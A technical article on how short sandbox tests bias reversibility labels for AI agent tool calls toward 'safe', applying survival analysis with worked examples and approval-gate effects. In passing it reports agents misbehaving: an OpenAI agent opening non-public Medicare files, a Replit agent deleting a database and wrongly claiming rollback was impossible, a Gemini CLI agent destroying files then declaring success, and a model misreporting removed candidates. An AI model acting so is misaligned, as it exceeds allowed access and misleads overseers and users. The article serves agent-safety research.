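# Right-censoring bias in reversibility labels for AI agent actions

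## What reversibility labels are and why a finite test skews them toward "safe"

A reversibility label records whether anyone can undo the effects of an AI agent's action. An agent here is a language model that can use software through tool calls, for example to delete a file, book a flight or change a server's settings. Nobody can check every tool call by hand, and most don't need checking because any mistake is easy to fix, such as a badly named file. With enough labelled examples, a developer can train a model to estimate, before a call runs, whether it will cause damage that no later step can repair, and can make the agent stop and ask in those cases.

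*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines a tool call by the action the agent sends, the response the tool returns, and the true state of the world before and after. The agent doesn't see that state, and the response can misreport it. For example, a payment tool may return an error even though the money has left the account, and an agent that trusts the error pays twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults, also separates the response from the side effect on databases, code repositories or account balances. Reversibility is a property of the side effect, so a label must be based on the state of the world, not the tool's response.

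*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is deleting it. Sending an email has no inverse, but a correction may be good enough, and Zhai and colleagues call such actions compensable. Settling a payment is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of some data. The simplest training label reduces these classes to two values: "safe" if no irreversible harm follows from the action, and "unsafe" if some does. A foolish or unauthorised action therefore still counts as safe if somebody can put it right.

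### Rules, judgements and outcomes

Reversibility labels can come from written rules, from a person or model judging each case, or from running the action and observing what happens. The method determines what is observed and for how long.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a rule-based filter that vets an agent's calls before they run. For every tool that changes data, a human author declares what kind of undo it has, on a five-tier scale.

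| Tier | What the author declares | Example from airline service | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the change | None | w |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own change while a stated condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another step makes up for the change at a named cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
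| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here w is the author's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1, and the loss is a fixed fraction that represents costs such as a cancellation fee. A series of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the filter rejects any series that scores below 0.80. The top tier is empty for the airline because cancelling and rebooking produces a new reservation number, so it doesn't restore the original booking exactly.

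The filter checks its rules against the current database. Kang and colleagues neither simulate the complete state that the call would produce nor run the undo that the rules propose, and they observe nothing after the call, so the observation time is zero. Their evaluation measures task reward in simulated customer service and does not test the tiers directly. Reward rose in eight of eighteen pairings of model and domain. On the airline tasks, with one small model, they also tried a version that kept only the empty top tier and so refused nearly every change to a booking. It gained 0.087 in reward, against 0.080 for the full set of tiers, so it is unclear whether the tiers add anything to plain caution.

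Rules do scale. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) declare classes for 536 tools. But a rule depends on what its author foresees, and an author can easily overlook time limits. None of the five relations in *POLAR* has a field for how long the undo stays available, though the author can write a deadline into a T2 condition.

Labels can also come from a reader who judges each case instead of applying fixed rules. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) wanted examples in which harm builds up over many steps. One model acted as the agent and another made up the replies of its tools, so no real tool ran. The researchers split each run at chosen decision points. For each split, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled the part before it and summarised what happened after it. This gave 75,180 examples: 34,100 "safe", 18,665 "unsafe" and 22,415 "potential unsafe", the last for cases that carry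 a real risk without explicit harmful intent. The labels cover safety in general, including fraud and harassment, so reversibility is at most one of the things they reflect.

Xiong and colleagues do consider delayed harm. In their opening example, an agent has set up a graphics workflow that depends on one version of a driver, and later plans to update the driver for a different job. The update would succeed but break the older workflow. However, this delay is measured in steps of a simulated run, and the run ends. A harm that would surface a week after the last step does not appear in the transcript GPT-5.5 labels. The model may still guess right, since its training data presumably includes a lot about driver updates, but the label would then rest on general knowledge rather than on anything that happened in the run.

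A tester can find out what a call does by running it, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's actions can't affect anyone's real files. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical office requests and stored the tool calls they made. It then replayed the 16,822 cases with substantive calls in a simulated company of 100 job candidates, 50 employees, 30 patient records and assorted files, starting every case from a fresh copy. In one case, a model asked to exclude all single mothers from a hiring round reported 20 candidates removed and 18 remaining, figures it had copied from its tool's simulated reply. In the replay, the same call removed 8 of the 100 candidates.

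Across all cases, 74.42% changed something in the company's state. The replay reads that state once the stored calls have run, and then the case ends, so it can't show later consequences, such as an employee looking for a missing file the next morning. If a call alters a system setting, the sandbox only stores the new value. Bonás and colleagues warn that "no change" does not prove a call harmless in another environment. Their warning concerns missing arguments and unmatched records, but it applies equally to harm that would appear only after the case ends.

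*Lumen-bench* replays a stored call from a known starting state and inspects the result. It does not try to undo anything or label reversibility, but a tester could extend the replay to do both. The tester would let the sandbox run for a limited time, watch for harm, and try to repair any that appeared. They would label the action "unsafe" if the repair failed and "safe" otherwise, then reset the sandbox for the next action. Learning reversibility from experience is an established idea in reinforcement learning, and Kang and colleagues trace it back to 2017. The weak point here is that the tester watches for only a limited time.

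### When the watching stops

Doctors face the same difficulty when they follow patients. *A flowgraph model for bladder carcinoma* starts from 957 people with bladder cancer. The tumour came back in 434 of them and progressed in 24. The other 499 had neither outcome at their last check-up. Some of them may relapse later, but the date of a clean check-up doesn't show which ones. Doctors know only that each of these patients went at least a certain number of months without recurrence. Statisticians call such a record right-censored because the event, if it happens, lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline.

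Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with records of this kind. As *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* explains, each patient's record has a time and an indicator, which is 1 if the event was observed and 0 if the record was censored. A patient who relapsed in month 7 becomes (7, 1), and one who was well at a last visit in month 36 becomes (36, 0). The second record is incomplete, but it still shows that the patient went at least 36 months without a relapse. *DeepSurv* notes that people who use standard regression typically discard such records, which can bias the model.

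Sandbox labelling makes a different error by keeping the censored records and counting them as cures. A test that has found nothing after one day supports the statement "no irreversible harm within a day", but the label "safe" leaves out the time limit.

The tester labels an action "unsafe" if harm appears during the test, and a longer test would not change that label. If the harm appears only later, the tester has already wrongly labeled the action "safe". Stopping early never causes a harmless action to be labeled "unsafe", so it can only inflate the share of safe labels. It does so most for the kinds of action whose harm is slow to appear. A faulty detector can push labels either way, but that fault is unrelated to when the test stops.

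Only labels based on observed outcomes are censored in the strict sense. A rule in *POLAR* has no observation period that could end too soon; if it is wrong, whoever wrote it misjudged the tool. The labels in *JANUS* are closer to censored data because the transcript ends, but the simulated session doesn't track time and nobody records when a harm appeared, so methods for censored data can't be applied. Both kinds of label can still have the same bias indirectly, if the rule-writer or the judging model learned what is harmless from short tests.

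Treating reversibility labels as censored records borrows a method from survival analysis. *TAUS*, a recent paper on survival analysis methods, notes their use in biology, medicine and engineering. None of the agent studies described above uses survival analysis, and no published study seems to have applied it to reversibility labels. The method suits these records because each action has a starting time, and its harm either has or has not appeared when the test stops. However, the numbers from other fields do not apply to agents, and there seem to be no published measurements of how long the irreversible effects of agents' actions take to appear. Any figure for that delay is an assumption until such measurements exist.

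### The quantities and their symbols

The observation window, W, is how long the tester watches for effects after an action. The target horizon, H, is how long "safe" is supposed to hold. If H is no longer than W, a completed test covers the whole target horizon and censoring causes no problem. Censoring becomes a problem when H is longer, as when users read a label based on a one-day test as permanent.

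Effect latency is the time from an action to the first appearance of its irreversible harm. Many actions never cause such harm and have no latency, so the chance of harm and its timing need separate symbols. The eventual-harm probability, π, is the probability that an action ever causes irreversible harm. Among actions that eventually do, the latency distribution, F(t), is the share whose harm has appeared by time t. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1.

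For harm to have appeared by time t, the action must be one of the harmful ones and its harm must have been quick enough. The probability of both together is πF(t). What remains is the survival function, the probability that no harm has appeared by time t:

S(t) = 1 − πF(t)

This curve starts at 1 and levels off at 1 − π, because the harmless actions never drop out. The more common formula is S(t) = 1 − F(t). *TAUS* uses it, but its event is death, which happens to everyone, and its F covers the whole population.

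The hazard is the probability of harm in the next short interval, given none so far, expressed as a rate. *Survival Analysis Part I* contrasts the two quantities: survival is about the event not having happened, hazard about its happening now. To derive the hazard, take a short interval of length Δ that begins at time t. The probability that harm first appears in it is π[F(t + Δ) − F(t)]. Dividing by S(t) restricts the calculation to actions that are still free of harm, and dividing by Δ turns the probability into a rate. As Δ shrinks, this becomes

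h(t) = πf(t) / (1 − πF(t))

where f(t) is the speed at which F is rising at time t. A low hazard is easy to mistake for a low π. If it lasts for months, it can add up to as much harm as a high hazard that is over by the evening.

### Two actions with the same risk

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a sandbox. Half overwrite an existing file, and the other half change a backup-retention setting, which determines how long a system keeps old backups. In both groups π is 10%, so about 500 actions in each will eventually cause irreversible harm.

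The groups differ only in timing. An overwrite destroys the old contents at once, and the loss tends to show soon, when a program or a colleague needs them. Shortening a retention period destroys nothing that day, but weeks later someone looks for an old version of a document and learns that the system has purged it.

Latencies in both groups follow an exponential distribution, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean latency. The tester watches every action for 24 hours. H is initially open-ended, so "safe" should mean permanently safe.

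| | File overwrites | Retention changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Eventual-harm probability, π | 10% | 10% |
| Mean latency, m | 2 hours | 30 days |
| Hazard just after the action, π/m | 5% per hour | 0.33% per day |
| Observation window, W | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The window is twelve times the mean latency of the overwrites and one thirtieth of the mean latency of the retention changes. These ratios are enough to calculate how many "safe" labels in each group are false.

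The exponential form is a convenient simplification, with a single parameter and arithmetic that is easy to check. It makes harm most likely to appear at the start, which fits an overwrite fairly well. A real retention change would more likely do no harm until the first backup expired, and a one-day test would then catch even less of the harm than the exponential form implies.

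## Defining the outcome and recording its timing

A tester who records only "safe" after a 24-hour test discards the information needed to correct that label later. Suppose someone discovers in week three that a retention change destroyed data. They then have to find the change's label, see that it rests on a one-day test, and work out which other labels are equally weak. They can do this if the tester recorded when observation began, when it ended, and what it could have detected.

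The tester must first decide which event to time. Harm is irreversible when damage has appeared and the means of repairing it have run out. These two events can happen weeks apart and in either order.

### Two clocks

Suppose an agent overwrites a file, and a backup keeps the old version for 30 days. If a colleague needs the old version on day 10, they restore it and no lasting harm follows. If nobody needs it until day 40, the backup is gone and the loss is permanent. Another possibility is that a nightly report starts using the wrong figures on day 10 and nobody notices until day 45. Somebody could have repaired that damage during the first 20 days, but it became irreversible on day 30, when the backup expired.

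Let D be the time when damage appears, N the time when somebody notices it, and U the time when the last working undo expires, all measured from the action. Somebody can repair the damage if N comes before U. Otherwise the damage is irreversible from D or U, whichever is later, and that later time is the effect latency. An action with no undo has U = 0. None of the 10,000 calls in the earlier example has an undo, so the effect latency there equals D.

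A sandbox test makes N unrealistically short because the tester is looking for damage and finds it soon after it appears, whereas an office worker has no reason to look. If backups are kept for 30 days, damage that appears on day 10 can be repaired in a long test, but in the office it may be permanent because nobody may notice it before the backup expires. Recording D and U separately lets anyone who uses the label apply their own estimate of how quickly people would notice.

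The undo period, U, can also be right-censored. A tester who restores the file after ten minutes learns only that U is longer than ten minutes, so the record is right-censored, like a patient's clean check-up. The same restore would fail on day 31, but a note with only the words "undo works" omits that limit. The provider's documentation may state a retention period, which the tester should copy into the record with the date they read it. But the stated period can be out of date if someone has since shortened it, as half the calls in the earlier example do.

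Running the undo also removes the effects the tester wanted to watch. The tester can avoid this by starting several copies of the sandbox from the same state. The tester leaves one copy alone and watches it for damage, then tries the undo once in each of the others at a different time, for instance after ten minutes, one day and 31 days.

The four-class scheme of Zhai and colleagues does not account for timing, because its definitions set no time limit on the undo. A deletion would change class on the day its backup expires. For each task, they also calculate the share of available actions that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They treat this share as a property of the tools, known before the agent starts work, but it can fall while the agent is working if backups expire.

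### What an undo has to restore

Waghmare and Sufi are more specific about the conditions for an undo. Their Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, have five levels.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state |
| R2 | Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to a state the user accepts |
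| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery exists, as when a secret has got out |

R1 has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the account that made the change must have permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Each condition can stop holding within hours, so an R1 rating needs a time attached. Waghmare and Sufi provide an optional field for the undo period. A company that claims R1 because it saves a copy before each call must also declare how long it keeps the copy.

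R3 is hard to reduce to a two-valued label because it covers both repairs that take an administrator an hour and repairs with no foreseeable end. The tester should set a limit on repair time in advance, such as one working day. Otherwise, two testers may label the same outcome differently.

Unstated assumptions like these can lead to different ratings even when a scheme has written definitions. Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's 536 tools and rated 148. These ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who performs the recovery and who might have seen the change. The comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed.

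Waghmare and Sufi also ran some of the undos. Their file experiment tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit in four situations, using four versions of a text file, for a total of 48 observations. When nobody had touched the file since the edit, all three methods restored it. When a colleague had since changed a different paragraph, putting back the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions. A more cautious method, which restores a file only if it is unchanged since the agent's edit, left the file as it was. The third method, a merge that compares the saved copy with the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge also stopped and left the decision to a person. In the last situation, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the edit.

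The next experiment used Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. It covered six tools in 16 situations, with two texts for each situation, and a full repeat of the 32 observations gave the same results. Git's documented command for undoing a commit (a saved version) worked in the ordinary case. During an unfinished merge, it lost the markers Git uses to recognize that a merge is under way. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the command removed that contributor's commit from the top of the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

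The agent created a table in SQLite, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but destroyed that row. A tester who compared only the start and end states would record a perfect recovery.

An undo can therefore become unacceptable long before it stops working, because it may also destroy later work built on the mistake. This problem doesn't show up in an ordinary sandbox, where nobody else is working. The tester can script edits by an imaginary colleague between the action and the undo, then record whether the undo removed the damage and whether the colleague's work survived.

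An action can have several recovery routes, each with its own undo period. In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, the undo period for rollback was effectively zero. A database can normally roll back a change until it is committed, but the tool they tested committed its changes before replying to the agent, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. Writing back the old values from a saved copy did work, provided nobody had altered the same row in the meantime.

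In the last experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated every case. Reopening the closed tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text from a rich editor. The browsers ran under different setups, so the choice of browser may not explain the whole difference. A labeller therefore can't give "close tab" a single label, and the record has to include the page and the software as well as the call.

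These experiments show which recovery routes worked under the test conditions. Waghmare and Sufi list expiring retention periods, simultaneous edits and permission changes as untested. Each successful recovery in their data therefore gives only a lower limit on U.

The tester should run the undo rather than rely on an agent's opinion of whether it will work. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database, then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data. A label based on the agent's advice would have wrongly marked the deletion as "unsafe".

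### When harm happens and when somebody notices

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events, largely from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date, Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days since the access |
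|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in UTC) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented it | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |

How much harm this did is debatable. Nobody can undo the reading of a file, and Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure in R4, but the portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The dates are useful either way, because the access happened at once and the time that passed afterward was delay in noticing it.

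Someone who dated the event by its discovery would record a latency of almost eight weeks and conclude that this kind of action does its damage slowly. A tester with a 24-hour window who missed the damage in the same way would have labeled the action "safe" even though the damage had occurred within the window. Waiting another week would not have changed the label without a better way to detect the damage.

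The Australian government's systems had missed the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). A clean log from those systems for late June would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Storing which detectors were running matters because "no harm found" means little without knowing what they could find.

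OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it is still reviewing older tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the review would reach back to November 2025. Such a review is possible only if detailed records of the runs survive. Similarly, a developer can correct reversibility labels in bulk only if the evidence behind each one still exists.

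The case also shows that different people notice at different times. For damage that is still repairable, N should be the time when someone able to repair it finds out. OpenAI had known about the access for at least 29 days when it emailed the agency. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches. Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. Until it does, a realistic N for harm to third parties has to allow for a possible delay between the developer finding out and telling them.

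### Periodic checks and interval censoring

Services Australia found the email in a "daily sweep" of its inbox, more than 35 hours after it arrived. Unlike most damage, an email is time-stamped. If a tester checks a sandbox once a week and finds a backup missing, they know only that it disappeared at some point since the last check. Statisticians call such an event interval-censored.

Each record holds two times, L and R. L is the time of the last check that found no harm, and R is the time of the first check that found it. If a check finds harm, the harm appeared after L and no later than R. If no check finds harm, R is infinite and the record is right-censored, so the same format covers both cases.

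The probability of an interval-censored record is the chance of being free of harm at L minus the chance of being free of it at R. With S(t) = 1 − πF(t), this becomes

S(L) − S(R) = π[F(R) − F(L)]

For the retention changes in the earlier example, π is 10% and the mean latency is 30 days. About 20.8% of the eventual harm has appeared by day 7, and about 37.3% by day 14. Multiplying the difference of 16.5 percentage points by π gives 1.65%, so a tester who checks 5,000 changes weekly should find about 82 new cases on day 14. A right-censored record contributes only S(L). The methods for estimating F need only these two expressions from the records.

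Storing R as the date of the harm makes every latency too long. With weekly checks, the error averages three or four days if harm is spread evenly over the week. That is tolerable when the mean latency is 30 days, but overwrites have a mean of two hours. A first check after 24 hours would find more than 99% of the harm whether the mean was two hours or four, so the data couldn't be used to distinguish the two. Checks should therefore start close together and spread out, for instance at ten minutes, one hour, four hours and one day, then weekly.

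A clean check counts as L only if it could have detected the harm. Vanlightly describes a second incident, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder had failed, so each move destroyed a file. The agent then listed the old folder, found it empty, and declared that stage complete. A tester who used that check as L would date the loss too late. The intervals don't help with some harms, because none of the tester's detectors can find them.

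Logs sometimes narrow the interval long after the event. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare access, yet Information Age's timeline places it within a window of about an hour. The tester should then store the narrow interval and record the date of discovery separately.

### What to store for each action

Six fields are enough to record all this. The proposed combination draws on survival analysis and the recovery tests above, and nobody seems to have tried it on agents.

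| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Start | Date, time and time zone of the call |
| Last clean check | The latest check that found no irreversible harm |
| Event interval | L and R if a check found harm, with the date of discovery if that was later |
| Reason observation ended | Harm found, planned end, crash, or somebody's decision |
| Detectors running | What each check could have found |
| Undo test | Route, time and result, whether later work survived, and any stated expiry date |

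The time zone matters because the Medicare access falls on 18 June or 19 June depending on which one is used. The reason a run ended matters more. If a tester stops the runs that look dangerous, or if an action crashes the sandbox, the runs that end early are riskier than the ones that continue. This is informative censoring, and standard survival methods give wrong answers when nobody has recorded why the runs ended.

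The six rows below are invented. Times after the start count from the call, and the target horizon H is 30 days.

| Row | Action | Start (UTC) | Last clean check | Event interval | Observation ended | Detectors running | Undo test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overwrite a file | 2 March, 09:00 | 2 hours | 2–3 hours | Harm found | File comparison, job alerts | Restore at 3 hours failed |
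| B | Shorten backup retention | 2 March, 09:30 | 24 hours | None | Planned end | Job alerts | Old setting put back at 10 minutes in a copy |
| C | Shorten backup retention | 3 March, 10:00 | 14 days | 14–21 days | Harm found | Weekly request for an old backup | Restore at 21 days failed |
| D | Shorten backup retention | 3 March, 10:30 | 28 days | 28–35 days | Harm found | Weekly request for an old backup | Restore at 35 days failed |
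| E | Delete a folder | 4 March, 09:00 | 6 hours | None | Sandbox crashed | File comparison | Not tried |
| F | Overwrite a file | 4 March, 11:00 | 30 days | None | Planned end | File comparison, job alerts | Restore at 30 days in a copy worked, later edits kept |

Each row determines a status at any time t. If R is at or before t, the status is "harm by t". If L is at or after t, the status is "none by t". Otherwise, the status is unknown. The next table shows these statuses beside the yes/no label each action would have received after one day.

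| Row | Yes/no label after 24 hours | Status at 24 hours | Status at H = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | Harm by 24 hours | Harm by 30 days |
| B | Safe | None by 24 hours | Unknown |
| C | Safe | None by 24 hours | Harm by 30 days |
| D | Safe | None by 24 hours | Unknown |
| E | Safe | Unknown | Unknown |
| F | Safe | None by 24 hours | None by 30 days |

The yes/no label is "safe" in five rows. By the 30-day standard, that label is correct for row F, incorrect for row C, and undecided for the other three for different reasons. Row B needed a longer test and a different kind of check. Job alerts report failed programs but wouldn't reveal a missing backup, so "none by 24 hours" is weak evidence even for those 24 hours. Restoring the old setting after ten minutes worked, but it wouldn't bring back a backup that the system had already purged.

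In row D the harm happened, but nobody can tell whether it came before or after day 30. A check on day 30 would have shown which, so the scheduled check times should always include H. In row E, someone should find out whether deleting the folder caused the crash.

Changing the horizon requires no new tests. At H = 35 days, row D becomes "harm by 35 days" and row F becomes unknown. At H = 14 days, rows C and D both become "none by 14 days".

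If a colleague reports in May that the change in row B made them lose a document, the tester enters an event interval, and the rule determines the status at later times. The tester should add the report as a new dated line and keep the old one, so that anyone who trained a model in April can see what the record contained at the time.

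## Calculating how many "safe" labels are wrong

A tester who knows π and F(t) for a type of action can calculate how many of its "safe" labels are wrong. The numbers below come from the hypothetical 10,000 tool calls, but the formulas hold for any values. They assume that the detectors catch every harm that appears during the test and that an "unsafe" label is always right.

Harm appears within the observation window with probability πF(W), so the tester labels that share of actions "unsafe" and the remaining 1 − πF(W) "safe". The false safe labels belong to the actions whose harm comes after the window closes, which are a share π(1 − F(W)) of the total. This gives two formulas:

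Observed harm rate = πF(W)

Share of "safe" labels that are false = π(1 − F(W)) / (1 − πF(W))

In the second formula, "safe" means permanently safe. If the label only has to hold until a target horizon H, harm after H doesn't make it false, and the numerator becomes π(F(H) − F(W)).

### The same risk, thirty times apart

In the example, π is 10% for both kinds of action and W is 24 hours. The mean latency is 2 hours for file overwrites and 30 days for retention changes.

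| | File overwrites | Retention changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Eventually harmful | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of that harm visible in 24 hours, F(W) | over 99.99% | 3.3% | 51.6% |
| Labelled "unsafe" | 500 | 16 | 516 |
| Observed harm rate | 10.0% | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Labelled "safe" | 4,500 | 4,984 | 9,484 |
| False safe labels | 0 | 484 | 484 |
| Share of "safe" labels that are false | 0% | 9.7% | 5.1% |

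Two equally dangerous actions appear to have a thirtyfold difference in risk only because of timing. With a target horizon of 30 days instead of forever, about 300 of the "safe" labels (3.2%) are false.

The 5.1% error rate is low mainly because most actions are harmless. Labelling every action "safe" without testing any would give an error rate of only 10%. The 24-hour test misses 48% of the 1,000 harmful actions and 97% of the harmful retention changes.

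The errors also fall almost entirely on one kind of action. A developer who assumed that 5.1% of all "safe" labels were false would doubt the overwrite labels, which are correct, and would correct only about half of the error in the others. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) describes a similar pattern in software vulnerabilities. Undiscovered vulnerabilities seem to cluster in certain source files, and the large majority of wrong labels are "not vulnerable". The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that a simple table of error rates could correct them.

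The tester can't calculate π from the observed rate alone. A rate of 0.33% fits both a π of 10% with slow harm and a π of 0.33% with harm that always appears within a day. The 24-hour labels give only the product of π and F(W), and separating the two requires information about how long harm takes to appear.

### How long bugs stay hidden

Software engineers have had this labelling problem for years. They train models to predict, when a programmer submits a change, whether it will introduce a bug. A change is labelled defective once somebody traces a bug to it, and clean if nobody has done so after a set waiting time, which corresponds to W. *IRJIT* (2022) calls the delay before a label arrives "verification latency" and notes that a change labelled clean can later turn out to be defective.

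*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes measurements by Cabral and colleagues, in which finding a bug took from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered a 90-day wait a good compromise between correct labels and up-to-date ones. But in a project where the median is 90 days, F(W) is 0.5, so half of the bug-causing changes are still labeled clean after that wait. If 20% of all changes cause bugs, 11% of the "clean" labels are false. The real share would be higher, because the median covers only discovered bugs.

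Bugs can also go undetected until a later version of a program. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, cite a study of 20 open-source systems from the Apache foundation in which, typically, 33% of the defects introduced in one version were found only in later versions.

Harm from agents' actions may surface faster or slower than programmers' bugs do, but the delays for bugs show that a three-month window can be too short.

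### Why more data does not help

With more examples, a model's predictions settle on the observed harm rate, which is the wrong number. The usual training method for a yes/no label minimises cross-entropy. If the model predicts a probability q of harm, the penalty is −log q when the label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − q) when it is "safe". Let x stand for what the model knows about an action, such as the tool and its arguments, and let p be the share of such actions labelled "unsafe". The average penalty is then

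−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The penalty's slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The penalty is therefore smallest when the model predicts the share of "unsafe" labels. With a fixed window, that share is π(x)F(W|x), but the developer wanted the model to predict π(x).

If the tester runs 5,000 retention changes, the observed rate will be about 0.33%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.16 percentage points. Running 500,000 changes shrinks the margin to 0.016 points, but the estimate is still thirty times too low.

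Researchers in online advertising derived the same relationship for delayed purchases. They want to predict whether someone who clicks an advertisement will buy something, but some buyers take days to decide. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) write the probability of an observed purchase as the probability of any purchase times the probability that it has already happened. This is πF(W|x) in other symbols. They conclude that ordinary training on such labels generally doesn't converge on the right model, however much data there is, and that its predictions tend to be too low. They propose reweighting the training examples to correct this. In *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, Yasui and Kato (2022) likewise show that the observed labels give a biased training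 objective.

The same mathematics applies to reversibility labels. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on a model trained to judge agent actions. Such a model would usually start from a language model that may already associate shorter backup retention with lost data. Training on the 24-hour labels would weaken that correct association.

### What happens at an approval gate

Suppose a developer makes the agent ask a person for approval whenever the predicted risk is above 2%. The true risk is 10% for both kinds of action, so the agent should ask about all 10,000 calls. With the learned probabilities, it asks about every overwrite but makes all 5,000 retention changes without asking, and about 500 of those changes eventually destroy something. The person approving thousands of overwrites could easily conclude that the agent is too cautious.

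Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because it would have to go below 0.33%, and the gate would then also stop fast-acting actions with a true risk of 0.5%, a quarter of the risk the developer was willing to accept. A somewhat longer test doesn't help much either, because the observed harm rate for retention changes passes 2% only after 6.7 days.

A cruder model that couldn't tell the two kinds of action apart would do better, because it would predict 5.2% for both and the gate would stop everything. A more capable model distinguishes them, so it loses this accidental protection.

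As before, 10% of the actions the gate stops are harmful, but it now stops only half of the harmful actions. Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) found the same pattern in real software in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*. Using 19 Apache projects with more than 4,000 defects, they trained 15 classifiers to predict which classes, the building blocks of a Java program, contained a defect.

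Falessi and colleagues trained each classifier twice on the same classes and measurements, such as size and number of authors, changing only the labels. One set of labels used only what people knew when the training period ended, and the other used what they knew at the end of the project. In the BookKeeper project, for example, a class called BookieProtocol was free of defects in releases seven and eight according to the early labels, but defective in both according to the late ones, because a bug had surfaced in between. They then tested both versions of each classifier against the late labels.

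With the early labels, recall (the share of defective classes found) was lower by a median of about 90%. Precision (the share of warnings that are right) did not differ significantly for most classifiers. This drop in recall is much worse than the halving at the gate, and it may not carry over to agents. But any system with a fixed cut-off can fail this abruptly, because it misses a whole group of cases once their predicted risk falls below the cut-off.

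### Why the test set does not reveal it

A developer normally checks the model on actions it hasn't seen. If the labels for those actions also come from a 24-hour window, this check won't reveal the error. The model predicts a 0.33% chance of harm for retention changes, and the test set labels 0.33% of them as harmful, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

A model that predicted the true 10% would look very inaccurate, because its predictions would imply 500 harmful actions among 5,000, while only 16 would be labeled harmful in the test set. The table gives the average cross-entropy penalty for retention changes, where lower is better.

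| Predicted risk | Penalty on 24-hour labels | Penalty on eventual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 0.022 | 0.575 |
| 10% | 0.113 | 0.325 |

A developer who picked the better score on the 24-hour labels would throw away the correct model.

The evidence from software is mixed on how often this happens. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) found that evaluations affected by undiscovered defects are unlikely to identify the best classifiers. Song and Minku used 13 GitHub projects to compare the performance a developer would have estimated from the labels available at the time with the performance on more reliable labels. The waiting time had a significant effect on the accuracy of these estimates. The differences were typically small but sometimes large, and they did not normally change which model performed best.

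However, all the models Song and Minku ranked learned from labels with a waiting time, so late bugs could distort the models in similar ways without changing their ranking. Their finding offers little reassurance to someone comparing an ordinary model with one that corrects for late harm, as in the table, where the ranking reverses.

### Recent actions look safer

So far, we have assumed that every action has the same observation window. This is rarely true in logs from working systems, because the developer collects actions over months and then records all the outcomes on one date. An action taken three months before that date has had about 90 days to show harm, while one taken the day before has had one day. For an action of age a, the probability of observed harm is πF(a).

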